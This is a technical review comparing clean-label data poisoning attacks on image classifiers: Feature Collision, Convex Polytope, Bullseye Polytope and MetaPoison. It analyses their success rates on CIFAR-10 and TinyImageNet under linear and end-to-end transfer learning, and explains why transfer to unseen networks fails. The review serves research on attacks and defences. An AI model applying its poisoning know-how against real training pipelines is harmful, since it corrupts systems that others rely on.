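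Bullseye Polytope's advantage may disappear at zero overlap because the victim's features are then too different from the substitutes'. Centring the target and averaging out errors both help only if the poisons keep roughly the same arrangement in the victim's network. The data fit this explanation but do not test it.

Aghakhani and colleagues point out that zero overlap is a stricter test than most poisoning research uses, because the attacker has neither the victim's network nor any of its training data except the poisons. Even so, the attacker's images came from CIFAR-10, with the same ten classes and format as the victim's, so this attacker knew more than one who had to guess what kind of pictures the extractor was trained on.

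### How much depends on the ensemble?

In *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning*, Zheng and Li object that Convex Polytope's transfer is limited and "highly relies on" an ensemble of several architectures. They cite earlier work for this claim and did not test Convex Polytope with different ensembles themselves.

Schwarzschild and colleagues compared Convex Polytope poisons made on one network with poisons made on several architectures. They used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and feature extractors pre-trained on a different dataset from the one used for fine-tuning. Against black-box victims, attacks made on one network had success rates of 8% with 50 poisons, 2.5% with 100 and 5% with 250. With several architectures, the rates for the same numbers of poisons were 22%, 28% and 37%. How far this gain would extend to a wholly unfamiliar victim depends on how closely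 the architectures used to make the poisons resembled those of the victims tested.

The objection is therefore right about Convex Polytope, but Feature Collision also depends on the ensemble. With 250 poisons, the ensemble raised Feature Collision's black-box success from 17% to 69%, a larger gain than Convex Polytope's. But when the attacker had the victim's exact network, the ensemble lowered Feature Collision's success with 250 poisons from 93% to 79%, and Convex Polytope's from 49% to 47%. This would be expected if the optimiser uses some of the perturbation budget on networks other than the victim's.

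The victim's feature vectors need not have the same length as the substitutes', because the loss compares the target with the poisons inside one network at a time. Zhu and colleagues' ensemble mixes networks with feature vectors of different lengths. Zheng and Li's second objection, that the poisons cannot surround the target unless the lengths match, is mistaken.

It is less clear whether the attacker needs several architectures or just several networks. In *MetaPoison*, which Zheng and Li cite, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) used 24 networks with a single architecture. Their attack simulates a few steps of the victim's training and adjusts the poisons so that those steps lead the network towards misclassifying the target. They kept the 24 networks at different stages of training and restarted each from new random weights when it reached the end. They found that poisons otherwise overfit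 to networks near the end of training and lose their effect on newly initialised ones.

Poisons made this way on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time against two other architectures. Poisons made on VGG13 worked much less well against ResNet20 than ResNet20 poisons did against VGG13. Zheng and Li's own attack used eight networks of one architecture and succeeded in 75–88% of attempts against the other architectures, depending on which architecture they used to make the poisons. They tried only three targets for each combination.

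These results show that a single architecture can be enough for some attacks, but not that it would be enough for the polytope attacks. Both studies trained the victim from scratch on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisons, and neither attack tries to surround the target in feature space. A better test would compare 18 networks of one architecture with 18 networks spanning six architectures, using the same five poisons and the same victims, but neither polytope paper includes one.

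## How often do the poisons work when the victim retrains only the final layer?

Linear transfer learning is the easiest kind of training to attack, because the victim's feature extractor stays frozen and the poisons don't move in its feature space. If the attacker has the exact extractor, Bullseye Polytope can succeed almost every time, although it still fails on some targets. Han and colleagues ran it with 500 poisons against a frozen ResNet-18 that the attacker knew, and it worked in 95–100% of trials. In the two polytope papers, the attacks worked about half the time on extractors that the attacker had never seen.

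### The shared test

Zhu and colleagues designed the test and Aghakhani and colleagues reused it. It assigns the CIFAR-10 training images by their position in each class:

- Images 1–4,800 of each class train the substitute networks and the victims' feature extractors.
- Images 4,801–4,850 of each class form the victim's fine-tuning set, 500 images in all.
- Frogs 4,851–4,900 are the 50 targets, which the attacker takes one at a time.

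The five poisons replace the ship images the attacker made them from, so the victim trains on 45 clean ship images and 5 poisoned ones. Xu and colleagues note that replacing images is easier for the attacker than adding them, because it also reduces the amount of clean data.

For each frog, the attacker makes a new set of poisons using the 18 substitute networks. Eight victims, six gray-box and two black-box, then each train a linear classifier on the 500 images. Aghakhani and colleagues trained their classifiers for 60 epochs (passes through the data).

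Each attack has 400 outcomes, so one outcome is worth 0.25 points of its average success rate. The outcomes are not independent, because a frog that is an easy target is likely to be misclassified by several victims. For a success rate near 42%, the standard error would be about 2.5 points if all the outcomes were independent, but about 7 points if all eight victims always gave the same result for a given frog. Comparisons between two attacks are more precise, because both are tested on the same frogs.

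### Feature Collision, Convex Polytope and the black-box victims

In Zhu and colleagues' test, the ensemble version of Feature Collision did not succeed more than half the time against any victim. Convex Polytope's success rate was near or above 50% against most of them. Aghakhani and colleagues put the average gap between the two attacks at 20 percentage points.

Neither team gives numbers for the success rates against the two black-box victims. Both plot them in charts beside the gray-box victims, and the averages that Aghakhani and colleagues quote cover all eight. Because only two of the eight are black-box, such an average can hide a large difference between the two groups. If an attack succeeded 55% of the time against gray-box victims and 35% against black-box ones, the average would still be 50%.

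Feature Collision's success rate also stays at or below 50% on the black-box networks, ResNet18 and DenseNet121. Aghakhani and colleagues write that Convex Polytope's advantage over Feature Collision was especially clear in the black-box setting. ResNet18 and DenseNet121 are both similar to some of the substitute networks, so neither is a hard test of transfer.

### How far ahead is Bullseye Polytope?

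Aghakhani and colleagues tested the poisons repeatedly during the 4,000 iterations. Averaged over all iterations and all eight victims, BP-3x succeeded more often than Convex Polytope by 7.44 percentage points, and BP-5x by 8.38.

Bullseye Polytope converged faster, which raises its success rate when averaged over all iterations. Suppose both attacks climb steadily to the same 50% success rate and stay there, but one takes 500 iterations and the other 1,500. Averaged over 4,000 iterations, the faster attack leads by 6.25 percentage points.

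Aghakhani and colleagues also stopped some runs after 800 iterations to save time. At that point, Convex Polytope had a success rate of 37.25%, the basic Bullseye Polytope 42.5% and BP-3x 47.25%, so BP-3x was 10 points ahead of Convex Polytope. In their 2021 talk, they also gave the lead in linear transfer learning as 10 points, though the slides do not link that figure to an iteration.

Neither attack changes the victim's accuracy on other images much. In the 800-iteration tests, the poisoned victims classified between 91.4% and 91.8% of the CIFAR-10 test set correctly, even when the attacker used more poisons or a larger budget. Zhu and colleagues found little difference between poisoned victims and victims trained on the clean 500 images. Checking accuracy on the standard test set would not reveal even the one intended error, because the frog targets come from CIFAR-10's training images.

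### Is frog to ship a typical pair?

Zhu and colleagues picked the frog and ship classes at random. To test whether the choice mattered, Aghakhani and colleagues ran BP-3x on all 90 ordered pairs of different classes. They used five targets per pair, 800 iterations and the same eight victims, which gives 40 outcomes per pair and 3,600 in total.

The attack succeeded in 40.83% of them, compared with 47.25% for the 50 frogs in the main setting. The main setting therefore flatters the attack by about 6 points. The differences between classes are much larger:

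| Class | Success rate as the poison class | Success rate as the true class |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 58.1% | 42.8% |
| Cat | 56.7% | 32.8% |
| Ship | 51.1% | 37.5% |
| Horse | 46.4% | 42.8% |
| Dog | 41.4% | 40.0% |
| Frog | 41.4% | 43.3% |
| Automobile | 36.7% | 43.1% |
| Bird | 35.8% | 41.1% |
| Deer | 24.4% | 43.9% |
| Airplane | 16.4% | 41.1% |

These rates are calculated from the counts for individual pairs. The printed total for automobile as the poison class is 142 successes, but the nine counts add up to 132, and 132 also fits the overall rate of 40.83%.

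The success rate depends far more on the poison class than on the target's true class. It ranges from 16% to 58% across poison classes, but only from 33% to 44% across true classes. Aghakhani and colleagues report that the attack had the most trouble moving targets into the airplane and deer classes. The choice of starting images, rather than the class itself, may be the reason. If the attacker always started from the first five images of the poison class, as in the main setting, every attack with airplane as the poison class used the same five pictures, which may have been poor starting points.

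Results for a single pair of classes are too noisy to interpret. BP-3x succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts to get a frog classified as a ship, but in none of 40 attempts to get a ship classified as a frog. The five frogs in this test were also the first five of the 50 targets in the main setting. If they did equally well there, the success rate for the other 45 frogs was about 43%, compared with 87.5% for the first five.

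### More poisons, or larger perturbations

An attacker who wants a higher success rate can add poisons or change each one more. Aghakhani and colleagues tried both, again with 800 iterations. They first varied the number of poisons, with the perturbation budget at 0.1:

| Poisons | Share of the fine-tuning set | Bullseye Polytope | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% | 28.0% | not reported |
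| 5 | 1% | 42.5% | 37.25% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 49.5% | not reported |
| 10 | 2% | 57.75% | 51.25% |
| 25 | 5% | 75% | not reported |

Each additional poison helps less than the one before. Going from three to five raises the success rate by about 7 percentage points per poison, while going from 10 to 25 raises it by little more than 1 point per poison. With 25 poisons, the attacker has altered half of the victim's ship images.

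They then kept five poisons and varied the perturbation budget for Bullseye Polytope:

| Budget (scale 0 to 1) | Brightness steps out of 255 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.55 | 4.5% |
| 0.03 | 7.65 | 33.0% |
| 0.05 | 12.75 | about 40% |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 42.5% |
| 0.2 | 51 | 39.75% |
| 0.3 | 76.5 | 43.25% |

Raising the budget above 0.05 has almost no effect. The success rates at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 differ by at most 3.5 percentage points, or 14 of the 400 outcomes. Aghakhani and colleagues found a similar trend for Convex Polytope on a smaller set of targets.

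Both papers use a perturbation budget of 0.1, which is larger than necessary. At 0.03, Bullseye Polytope keeps more than three quarters of its success, and the pictures are much less distorted.

### Why the attack fails

Aghakhani and colleagues traced most failures to clean frog images that lie very close to the target in feature space, and in most of these cases the victim also labelled a few of the poisons as frogs.

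A linear classifier can't raise the ship score at one point without also raising it nearby. During training, every poison near the target pushes the score there towards "ship", and every clean frog near it pushes towards "frog". An extreme case shows what decides the outcome. Suppose $n_p$ poisons and $n_f$ clean frogs all have exactly the target's feature vector, so the classifier must give all of them the same probability $q$ of being a ship. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, adds $-\log q$ for each poison and $-\log(1-q)$ for each frog:

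$$L(q) = -n_p \log q - n_f \log(1-q).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $q = n_p/(n_p + n_f)$. With five poisons and six frogs, $q$ is 45%, and the classifier labels the target and all five poisons "frog". With seven poisons and the same six frogs, $q$ is 54%, and it labels the target, the poisons and the frogs "ship".

In this example, adding poisons changes the result, but a larger perturbation budget does not, because the poisons are already on the target. Real feature vectors never coincide exactly, so a real classifier has some room to separate the poisons from the frogs. But the poisons and the clean frogs still pull the classifier in opposite directions, and the attacker can change only the poisons, because the frozen extractor keeps the feature vectors of the target and the clean frogs fixed.

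Aghakhani and colleagues considered two reasons why more poisons might help. A larger set might bring the poisons' average closer to the target, or it might make the classifier more likely to learn the ship label around the target. The Bullseye loss generally did not fall as they added poisons, which counts against the first reason and leaves the second. The loss also stopped falling once the budget exceeded 0.05, so raising the budget further did not bring the average closer to the target either.

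It is less clear why the loss stops falling, since a larger budget gives the optimiser more freedom and should lower the loss at least a little. One possible reason is dropout, whose random noise keeps the loss above zero even when the poisons are well placed.

Han and colleagues' white-box tests show a similar contrast between the attacks. As the budget rose from 8 to 16 to 22 brightness steps, Feature Collision's success rate rose from 15% to 25% to 35%, while Bullseye Polytope's was 100%, 100% and 95%, a drop of one trial out of 20. A plausible explanation is that Feature Collision has to move each poison all the way to the target, so the pixel limit still restricts it at budgets that are already large enough for Bullseye Polytope. But Bullseye Polytope succeeded in every trial at the smallest budget, so a larger one could not have raised its success rate.

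### How many poisons does the victim mislabel?

Aghakhani and colleagues also measured how often the victims gave the poisons their correct label, "ship". With five Bullseye Polytope poisons, the victims labelled 85.4% of them correctly at a budget of 0.2 and 86.1% at 0.3, so a victim mislabels about 0.7 of the five on average. Even if all the mislabelled poisons belonged to failed attacks, each failure would have only about 1.2 on average, so the "few" mislabelled poisons are usually one or two.

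These errors are a little surprising, because Zhu and colleagues chose the settings to make victims overfit. ResNet18 has 512 features and the fine-tuning set has 500 images, so some linear classifier can almost certainly label every image correctly, but the victims' training stops before finding it. A victim who trained more gently would probably mislabel more poisons and be harder to attack.

With ten poisons, the victims labelled 89.0% of Bullseye Polytope's poisons correctly and 85.2% of Convex Polytope's. This difference could account for some of Bullseye Polytope's 6.5-point lead, but both could also result from centring the poisons on the target. Centring might make the classifier more likely to give the ship label to everything in the target's neighbourhood, including the poisons and the target.

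### Easy and hard targets

If nearby clean frogs protect a target, some targets should be much harder to attack than others, even for an attacker who has the victim's extractor. Xu and colleagues tested this on a frozen ResNet-18 pre-trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10. On top of it, they trained 100 linear classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 images, each from a different random start and for 40 epochs. For each test image, they averaged the confidence in the true class over all classifiers and epochs. Among the images that every classifier got right at the end of training, they attacked the 50 with the highest averages and the 50 with the lowest.

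| Attack | Hard targets (highest confidence) | Easy targets (lowest confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |
| Feature Collision | 1.2% | 28.4% |

Half of the attacks on hard targets failed even though the attacker had the victim's exact extractor, so a poor match between substitute and victim can't be the only cause of failure. The result indirectly supports Aghakhani and colleagues' explanation, since a classifier is likely to be confident about a frog that lies among other frogs. However, Xu and colleagues measured confidence during training, not the distance to the nearest clean images.

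Success varies between targets, so the owner of a particular frog picture may face a risk well above or below the 47.25% average that BP-3x achieved on the 50 frogs. An attacker who doesn't care which frog the network misclassifies can pick an easy one. Xu and colleagues argue that an average over random targets mixes easy and hard ones, and recommend reporting results on the hardest targets.

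## What happens when the victim retrains the whole network?

When the feature extractor is frozen, training moves only the decision boundary. In end-to-end fine-tuning, the victim retrains every layer, so the features of the poisons and the target also change. Aghakhani and colleagues found that Convex Polytope succeeds less than 5% of the time in this setting if the attacker surrounds the target only in the last layer's features, as in linear transfer learning.

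The retraining in these tests was fairly gentle. The victims started from the same pre-trained networks as before and retrained on the same 500 images. Zhu and colleagues set Adam's learning rate to 0.0001, a thousandth of the rate they used for linear transfer, and still made the victims overfit. Aghakhani and colleagues describe the retrained feature space as only slightly different from the original, but the change was enough to defeat almost every last-layer attack.

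### Why the last layer is not enough

This can happen in network A, whose only feature is the sum of the two pixels. Suppose the poisons are the two ships (0.2, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.5), with features 0.8 and 1.4. The target, (0.6, 0.4), has the feature 1.0, which lies between theirs. The victim also has a clean frog at (0.5, 0.4), with the feature 0.9.

If the victim freezes A, no linear classifier can fit all three training images, because the clean frog's feature lies between those of the two ships. Retraining A can lower the weight on the first pixel from 1 to 0.4. The ships' features then become 0.68 and 0.86, the clean frog's becomes 0.60, and the target's becomes 0.64. A boundary at 0.66 separates the ships from the clean frog, and the target is on the frog side.

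The clean frog caused this change. The target isn't in the training set, but it moved with the frog because the two pictures are similar. Zhu and colleagues expect the same to happen in deep networks. Since all the poisons belong to one class, if the victim retrains every layer, the network can probably learn to tell them from the target and will still classify the target correctly.

Shafahi and colleagues observed this with Feature Collision. Retraining moved a poison back to its own class, and the decision boundary hardly rotated even with 50 poisons. To make the attack work, they blended a faint copy of the target into each base image, which they called watermarking. With about 50 watermarked poisons, they reached success rates of up to 60% on a network whose weights they knew.

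The few last-layer successes in Zhu and colleagues' test also fit their explanation. The attack never worked on ResNet50, although the ensemble contained that architecture. It worked most often on ResNet18, which was not in the ensemble but probably generalises less well. This evidence is weak because the success rates are close to zero and each victim was tested on 50 frogs. One success adds 2 percentage points, so the ranking depends on a few pictures.

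### Surrounding the target at several depths

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to surround the target inside the network as well as at its end. They cut each substitute network into $n$ blocks by depth. In networks similar to ResNet, they make the cuts at the pooling layers, which shrink the grid of values that passes through the network. Let $\phi_{1:l}^{(i)}(x)$ be the output of network $i$ after image $x$ has passed through its first $l$ blocks, so that $\phi_{1:n}^{(i)}$ is the whole feature extractor. The multi-layer objective of Zhu and colleagues is to minimise

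$$\sum_{l=1}^{n} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\left\| \phi_{1:l}^{(i)}(x_t) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_{l,j}^{(i)} \, \phi_{1:l}^{(i)}(x_p^{(j)}) \right\|^2}{\left\| \phi_{1:l}^{(i)}(x_t) \right\|^2} .$$

Each numerator is the squared residual at the end of one block in one network. Every block of every network has its own list of coefficients $c_{l,j}^{(i)}$, which must again be non-negative and sum to one. If each of the 12 substitutes in this test had four blocks, the attacker would need 48 lists of five coefficients instead of 12. The perturbation budget stays the same.

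The denominators matter more here than in the last-layer attack, because early blocks usually output far more numbers than late ones. In a ResNet18 built for CIFAR-10 images, the first group of residual layers outputs 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 values, while the final feature vector has 512.

Surrounding the target at one depth does not guarantee that the poisons surround it at the next. A convolution, the main operation in these networks, is linear (apart from a constant offset), so it preserves weighted averages. The activation function that follows usually doesn't. ReLU, the common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the poisons are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with the target halfway between them at (0, 0). ReLU moves the poisons to (1, 0) and (0, 1) and leaves the target at (0, 0), so the target is no longer on the segment between them. The objective therefore needs a separate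 term for each depth.

Bullseye Polytope uses the same blocks but fixes every coefficient at $1/k$, so it doesn't have to search for them. The average of the poisons' outputs should match the target's output after every block in every substitute network.

### Why might shallower blocks help?

Zhu and colleagues argue that a linear classifier generalises worse when trained on the output of an early block than on the full extractor's features. The target's features at that depth should therefore be more likely to move away from those of other frogs during training, which must happen for the attack to succeed. They also argue that each shortened network acts as an extra substitute of a different depth, which makes the ensemble more varied.

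Both arguments depend on the hope that suitable poisons exist. Zhu and colleagues infer that small perturbations can "hopefully" move the polytope close to the target even in a retrained network. They base this on the misleading directions that Tramèr and colleagues found to be shared across networks, and on the fact that ordinary networks can react strongly to small changes in their input.

Zhu and colleagues tested only the combined effect. Poisons made with the multi-layer objective worked far more often than last-layer poisons, which is strong evidence that the extra blocks help. They did not vary the number of blocks, remove the shallow ones, or compare the extra blocks with an equal number of extra networks. Any of these tests would have helped separate the two reasons.

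The argument about generalisation also has a gap. The victim trains only one classifier, at the end of the network, and the later blocks can still correct errors from the early ones.

The linearity of convolutions suggests another reason, which neither paper gives. If the target's output after some block is a weighted average of the poisons' outputs, the next convolution will preserve that average whatever its new weights are. The victim can separate the target from the poisons only through the non-linear steps or by changing the earlier blocks. Surrounding the target at several depths would therefore leave retraining fewer ways to separate them. It can't remove all of them, because usually no average of ship pictures altered by at most 0.1 per pixel matches the pixels of a frog picture.

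### Success rates with several layers

With the multi-layer objective, Convex Polytope succeeded more than 60% of the time against each of Zhu and colleagues' four gray-box victims. That is higher than most of its linear transfer results, which were around 50%, even though end-to-end fine-tuning is supposed to be harder to attack.

One possible reason is that retraining every layer lets the network fit all 500 images, including the poisons. In linear transfer, most failures involved a classifier that labelled some of the poisons as frogs. The multi-layer poisons might also be better in general. In their introduction, Zhu and colleagues credit the multi-layer objective with high success in both kinds of transfer learning, but their linear transfer tests used only the last layer, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

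Aghakhani and colleagues repeated the end-to-end test with the same 12 substitutes and eight victims, stopping each attack after 1,500 iterations. The leads below are percentage-point differences at that stage.

| Victims | Lead of Bullseye Polytope over Convex Polytope | Lead of BP-3x over Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 18.25 | 26.75 |
| MobileNetV2, ResNet18 and DenseNet121 (black-box) | about 18 | about 24 |
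| GoogLeNet (black-box) | about 0 | about 0 |
| The four gray-box victims | about 23 | about 35 |

The last row is calculated from the others, taking the lead on GoogLeNet as zero. Aghakhani and colleagues write that Bullseye Polytope's advantage is greatest in the black-box setting, but in percentage points it is greater in the gray-box setting. The advantage could still be greatest in the black-box setting as a ratio of success rates, if Convex Polytope did poorly there.

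These leads are much larger than in linear transfer, where BP-3x was 7.44 points ahead on average over the run. They are also more reliable, since a lead of 26.75 points over eight victims and 50 frogs means 107 more successes out of 400. Neither attack had much effect on the victims' accuracy on other images.

Part of BP-3x's lead may come from stopping Convex Polytope early. Convex Polytope converges more slowly than Bullseye Polytope, and Zhu and colleagues allowed it up to 4,000 iterations. Since success rates cannot exceed 100%, a 35-point lead means that Convex Polytope averaged at most about 65% against the gray-box victims in the shorter runs. That is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' results only if BP-3x succeeded nearly every time. Otherwise, Convex Polytope did worse here than in its original test, and more iterations might have narrowed the gap. At 1,180 minutes per target,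 longer runs were hardly practical.

Anyone repeating the test also needs the corrected version of the Convex Polytope code. On 10 January 2020, Zhu, Huang and colleagues announced that they had fixed a bug in its end-to-end setting, and invited people who had trouble with that setting to try again. The script had not passed the setting to the function that makes the poisons, so users who switched it on before the fix were probably testing last-layer poisons against fully retrained victims. Those poisons would nearly always fail.

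The bug cannot explain the success rates above 60% in the original paper, since it would have lowered them. It probably did not affect the comparison with Bullseye Polytope either, because Convex Polytope's slow iterations in the end-to-end runs suggest that it was searching for coefficients in several layers.

In both papers, the victim retrains the network only once, on data that contains the poisons. Neither paper tests whether the poisons remain effective if the victim later updates the network with new, clean images. Zhao and colleagues list poisons that survive such updates as a subject for future research.

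### The GoogLeNet exception

None of the attacks transferred to GoogLeNet. Zhu and colleagues suggest that its architecture differs more from the substitutes than the other victims' architectures do, which makes it harder to find perturbations whose polytope survives retraining. Aghakhani and colleagues saw the same failure and gave the same explanation.

Neither team tested whether the mismatch in architecture causes the near-zero success rate against GoogLeNet. They could do so by adding GoogLeNet networks to the ensemble, as both teams did for linear transfer, and attacking the same victim again. If the success rate rose to the level of the other gray-box victims, the mismatch would be the likely cause. If it stayed near zero, the cause would more likely be something about how GoogLeNet retrains.

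An unfamiliar architecture does not always stop the attack. MobileNetV2 was also missing from the ensemble, but Bullseye Polytope beat Convex Polytope on it by at least 10 percentage points, so it must have succeeded at least 10% of the time. In linear transfer, Zhu and colleagues found that poisons made with the same 12 substitutes could work on victims with very different architectures. The attack's failure on GoogLeNet therefore seems to require both an unfamiliar architecture and a retrained extractor.

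GoogLeNet is also the only one of the eight victims without shortcut connections, which carry a block's input forward past some of its layers. All four substitute architectures have shortcuts. Shortcuts might help an arrangement of poisons in one block persist into the next, and an attack optimised on networks with shortcuts might depend on that. This is a guess, and a single victim can't confirm it. Testing a second architecture without shortcuts, such as VGG, would have shown whether GoogLeNet is a special case.

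### Optimising for the retraining itself

The polytope attacks search for an arrangement of poisons that will survive retraining, but they do not simulate the retraining. MetaPoison (Huang et al.) simulates two training steps each time it updates the poisons.

The MetaPoison paper compared its attack with Feature Collision on a victim that fine-tunes all of its layers on the whole CIFAR-10 training set. The attacker knew the pre-trained weights, and the tests covered two pairs of classes with 30 targets for each pair. MetaPoison reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images (0.05%). It also worked without a watermark, whereas Feature Collision failed without one.

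Huang and colleagues then plotted the features for one successful attack with five poisons. Before fine-tuning, the poisons were not close to the target, or even among the images of the target's true class. After fine-tuning, the target had crossed to the poison class's side of the boundary. An attack on a retrained network can therefore succeed even if the poisons don't start out close to the target in the last layer's features.

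Huang and colleagues compared MetaPoison only with Feature Collision here, so their result does not show that MetaPoison would beat the polytope attacks in the same setting. The polytope attackers also did not know the victim's weights, and their five poisons made up 1% of a much smaller training set.

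## Why do independent tests find much lower success on unseen networks?

Zhu and colleagues and Aghakhani and colleagues each tested their own attack, using a test that Zhu and colleagues had designed. In linear transfer learning, about half of the attempts succeeded. Schwarzschild and colleagues later ran six poisoning and backdoor attacks on one common benchmark. When the attacker had not seen the victim's network, Convex Polytope succeeded in 7% of the CIFAR-10 trials and Bullseye Polytope in 8.5%.

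### The benchmark

In the CIFAR-10 version, Schwarzschild and colleagues pre-trained the feature extractors on CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes. The victim freezes the extractor and trains a linear classifier on 2,500 images, the first 250 of each CIFAR-10 class. The attacker can alter 25 images of the poison class, changing each pixel value by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps, which is less than a third of the limit in the original tests.

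Each of 100 trials has a randomly chosen target, poison class and set of base images, and every attack is tested on the same 100 trials. The attacker makes the poisons using one network, a ResNet-18. The victim uses that same network in the white-box trials and a VGG11 or a MobileNetV2 in the black-box trials. The reported black-box figure is the average of the two.

The second version uses TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 small training images in 200 classes. The extractors learn from the first 100 classes, and the victim trains the classifier on the other 100, with 250 poisons among the images. The attacker has a VGG16, and the black-box victims use a ResNet-34 or a MobileNetV2.

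| Attack | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | TinyImageNet, white-box | TinyImageNet, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

These figures come from the paper's main table. The project page of Schwarzschild and colleagues lists 32% instead of 2% for Feature Collision in the last column. This is probably a typo, because the paper gives 2% in two places. A table in the paper's appendix gives Convex Polytope 24% and 4.5% on CIFAR-10, while the main table gives 33% and 7%. Bullseye Polytope's CIFAR-10 transfer figures are the same in both tables.

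The independent tests allow the attacker a generous number of poisons. On CIFAR-10, poisons make up a tenth of the training images in the poison class, the same share as in the original tests, and on TinyImageNet they make up half. To estimate how many images one attacker could realistically control, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the class.

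### Is Bullseye Polytope ahead on unseen networks?

On CIFAR-10 the benchmark can't tell. The standard error of a success rate $p$ measured in $N$ trials is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} .$$

With 100 sets of poisons and two black-box victims, $N$ is 200. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 17 times (8.5%, with a standard error of 1.97 points) and Convex Polytope 14 times (7%, with a standard error of 1.80 points). If the two results are treated as independent, the 1.5-point gap has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Equally effective attacks would often differ by at least three successes by chance. Separating 7% from 8.5% by two standard errors would take about 2,500 outcomes per attack.

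Some of those successes may not be due to the poisons. The benchmark's clean classifiers, trained on only 2,500 images, correctly label about 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images with MobileNetV2 and 75% with VGG11. If the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 2.5% of randomly drawn targets would be classified as the poison class without any attack. Unless such targets were excluded, they are counted in the 7% and the 8.5%.

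On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded against unseen networks in 21 of 200 trials (10.5%) and Convex Polytope in 2, a gap too large to be chance. The white-box gap on CIFAR-10 is also too large to be chance, since the success rates of 85% and 33% are almost nine standard errors apart. Bullseye Polytope is much stronger on a network the attacker has, and somewhat stronger on unseen networks in one of the two datasets.

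### New weights are enough to break the attack

Aghakhani and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 poisons that Schwarzschild and colleagues had shared and tested them on more victim networks. These included a ResNet-18 with different weights, which makes it a gray-box victim, and two deeper networks from the same family.

| Victim's extractor | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
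| The attacker's own ResNet-18 | 22% | 33% | 85% |
| ResNet-18 with other weights | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| ResNet-34 | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| VGG11 | 7% | 8% | 9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 7% | 7% | 7% |

Bullseye Polytope's success rate drops 75 points when only the network's weights change. Switching to another architecture lowers it by at most 4 more points, which could be chance with 100 trials per victim. The poisons must have fitted details of one network that another network with the same architecture does not share.

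In the original tests, by contrast, gray-box victims were easy to attack. The difference is probably due to the ensemble, which in those tests included networks with the same architecture as each gray-box victim.

### What else differs from the original tests?

Schwarzschild and colleagues also started from a setup close to each attack's original test and changed one thing at a time. The Convex Polytope setup used five poisons among 500 CIFAR-10 images, a budget of 25.5 brightness steps, and a frozen ResNet-18. The Feature Collision setup used 50 poisons and AlexNet, a small network that the victim retrained in full. In both setups the attacker had the victim's exact network, so most of these figures measure how fragile a white-box attack is.

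| Setting | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 92% | 88% |
| Augmentation and normalisation, with Adam | 42% | 37% |
| Augmentation and normalisation, with SGD | 51% | 12% or 19% |
| Budget of 8 brightness steps | 7% | 80% |
| Extractor pre-trained on CIFAR-100 | 16% | 100% |
| The class pair from the original paper | 80% | 83% |
| Unseen architecture | 4% | 16% |

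**Augmentation and the optimiser.** Data augmentation trains the network on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the training pictures, and SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the usual optimiser for such networks. Schwarzschild and colleagues report two success rates for Convex Polytope when both are used, 19.09% in the main text and 12% in the appendix. Exactly 100 trials can't produce a rate of 19.09%, so that figure probably comes from a different run.

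Data augmentation accounts for most of the steep fall in success. It cut Convex Polytope's success rate from 88% to 37% even with Adam still in use. The evidence that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison is weaker than Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest. Feature Collision did slightly better with SGD than with Adam, although the difference is within the noise. They also list SGD as the optimiser for all their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s, so it is unclear which step of the Convex Polytope runs used Adam.

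Data augmentation probably hurts the attack because it produces a better feature extractor. The clean ResNet-18 classified 87% of test images correctly without augmentation and 95% with it. An extractor that gives nearly the same features to an image and its shifted copy should also respond less to fine pixel patterns, which are all the attacker can add.

Cutting the perturbation budget to 8 steps almost eliminated Feature Collision's success but lowered Convex Polytope's by only 8 points. In the test by Aghakhani and colleagues, Bullseye Polytope also kept more than three quarters of its success at nearly the same budget. A smaller budget therefore can't explain a success rate of 8.5%.

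Reducing the allowed perturbation made sense. Schwarzschild and colleagues show the noisy aeroplane that Convex Polytope produced and a cat that the original form of Feature Collision made unrecognisable. A labeller might well have thrown out such images.

Convex Polytope was the only one of the four attacks in this comparison whose success rate did not fall when the feature extractor was pre-trained on CIFAR-100; it rose to 100%. Schwarzschild and colleagues don't explain the rise. One possibility is that an extractor that wasn't trained to separate frogs from ships places the target less firmly among the other frogs, so there are fewer clean images right beside it to keep it classified correctly.

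So although the early tests weren't real transfer learning, that shortcut did not inflate Convex Polytope's white-box result.

**Class pairs.** Schwarzschild and colleagues write that success depends heavily on the class pair. But the pair used in the original paper, frog to ship, was no easier for Convex Polytope than a random pair, with success rates of 83% and 88% respectively.

Attack success depends on the size of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues enlarged the training set while keeping the share of poisons at 1%, this time under the benchmark's own rules. Convex Polytope succeeded in 19% of white-box trials with 5 poisons among 500 images, 33% with 25 among 2,500, and 4% with 500 among 50,000. The benchmark uses 2,500 images, the size at which the attack did best.

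Convex Polytope's uneven coefficients probably cause the decline. With hundreds of poisons, many would hardly move, while the number of clean frogs keeps growing. Bullseye Polytope does not seem to have this problem. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), which introduces the EPIC defence, reports that Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 86 of 100 white-box trials with 500 poisons among 50,000 images.

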